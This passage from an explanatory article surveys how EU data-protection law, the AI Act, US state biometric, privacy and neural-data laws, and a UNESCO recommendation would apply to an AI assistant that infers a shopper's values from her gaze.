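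The regulation protects some kinds of data more strongly, including data about health, sex life, political opinions and "religious or philosophical beliefs". A company normally needs explicit consent to use them. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also applies to data that can reveal such information indirectly. So inferring from gaze that Elena believes animals shouldn't suffer for her convenience may well count as processing a philosophical belief, while inferring that she likes brown eggs wouldn't. Many values between these cases, such as caring about craftsmanship or punctuality, matter a lot to people but probably get only ordinary protection.

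Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This could stop an employer from using gaze to see who is bored in a meeting. The ban doesn't cover an assistant that infers Elena's values while she shops at home, both because she isn't at work or in education and because a value isn't an emotion.

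A more relevant ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by, among other things, their political opinions or their religious or philosophical beliefs. The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so gaze could qualify. A company that used gaze to label people as ethical vegans would be taking a serious legal risk. A company whose assistant only learned which eggs to order could argue that it wasn't sorting anyone, and the Act's wording leaves room for dispute.

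The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or subliminal techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Asking Elena to confirm an order whenever her gaze rests on the cheap eggs might distort her decision. Buying a few boxes of the wrong eggs would hardly be significant harm, but taking out an expensive loan because of an offer timed the same way might be.

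### American state laws and UNESCO

Illinois has one of the strictest American laws on biometric data, and people can sue companies under it. The law covers scans of the retina, iris and face, but doesn't list gaze direction. A company could therefore be liable for scanning someone's iris without consent, but might not be for inferring their values from where they look.

California's general privacy law is more useful here because it explicitly covers inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological tendencies. Californians can ask a company subject to the law to show or delete these inferences, but the company generally doesn't need their consent to make them.

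Several states have also passed laws on neural data, but these mostly protect what a brain-reading headband would record and leave out gaze, even if both reveal the same thing. This is because a camera that films someone's eyes records movement instead of nerve activity. California covers data from measuring activity in the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Colorado protects only data that companies use or intend to use for identification. Montana excludes the physical effects of neural activity and names pupil dilation as an example. Connecticut covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord).

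Washington State's health privacy law instead covers health information that companies infer from data unrelated to health. Samsung, which makes a headset with gaze control, uses similar wording in its statement on consumer health data, which includes "proxy, derivative, inferred or emergent data". Whether such a rule applies depends on what the company infers, not on which sensor it used. The Washington law would cover a guess that Elena is depressed but not a guess that she cares about hens. A law that applied the same principle to values would cover guesses drawn from her gaze, her purchases or her viewing time.

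UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It mainly covers technology that measures or influences the nervous system, but it also addresses other bodily data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. This probably comes closest to covering gaze as evidence of values. However, it isn't binding, so Elena couldn't rely on it against a company unless her country made it law.
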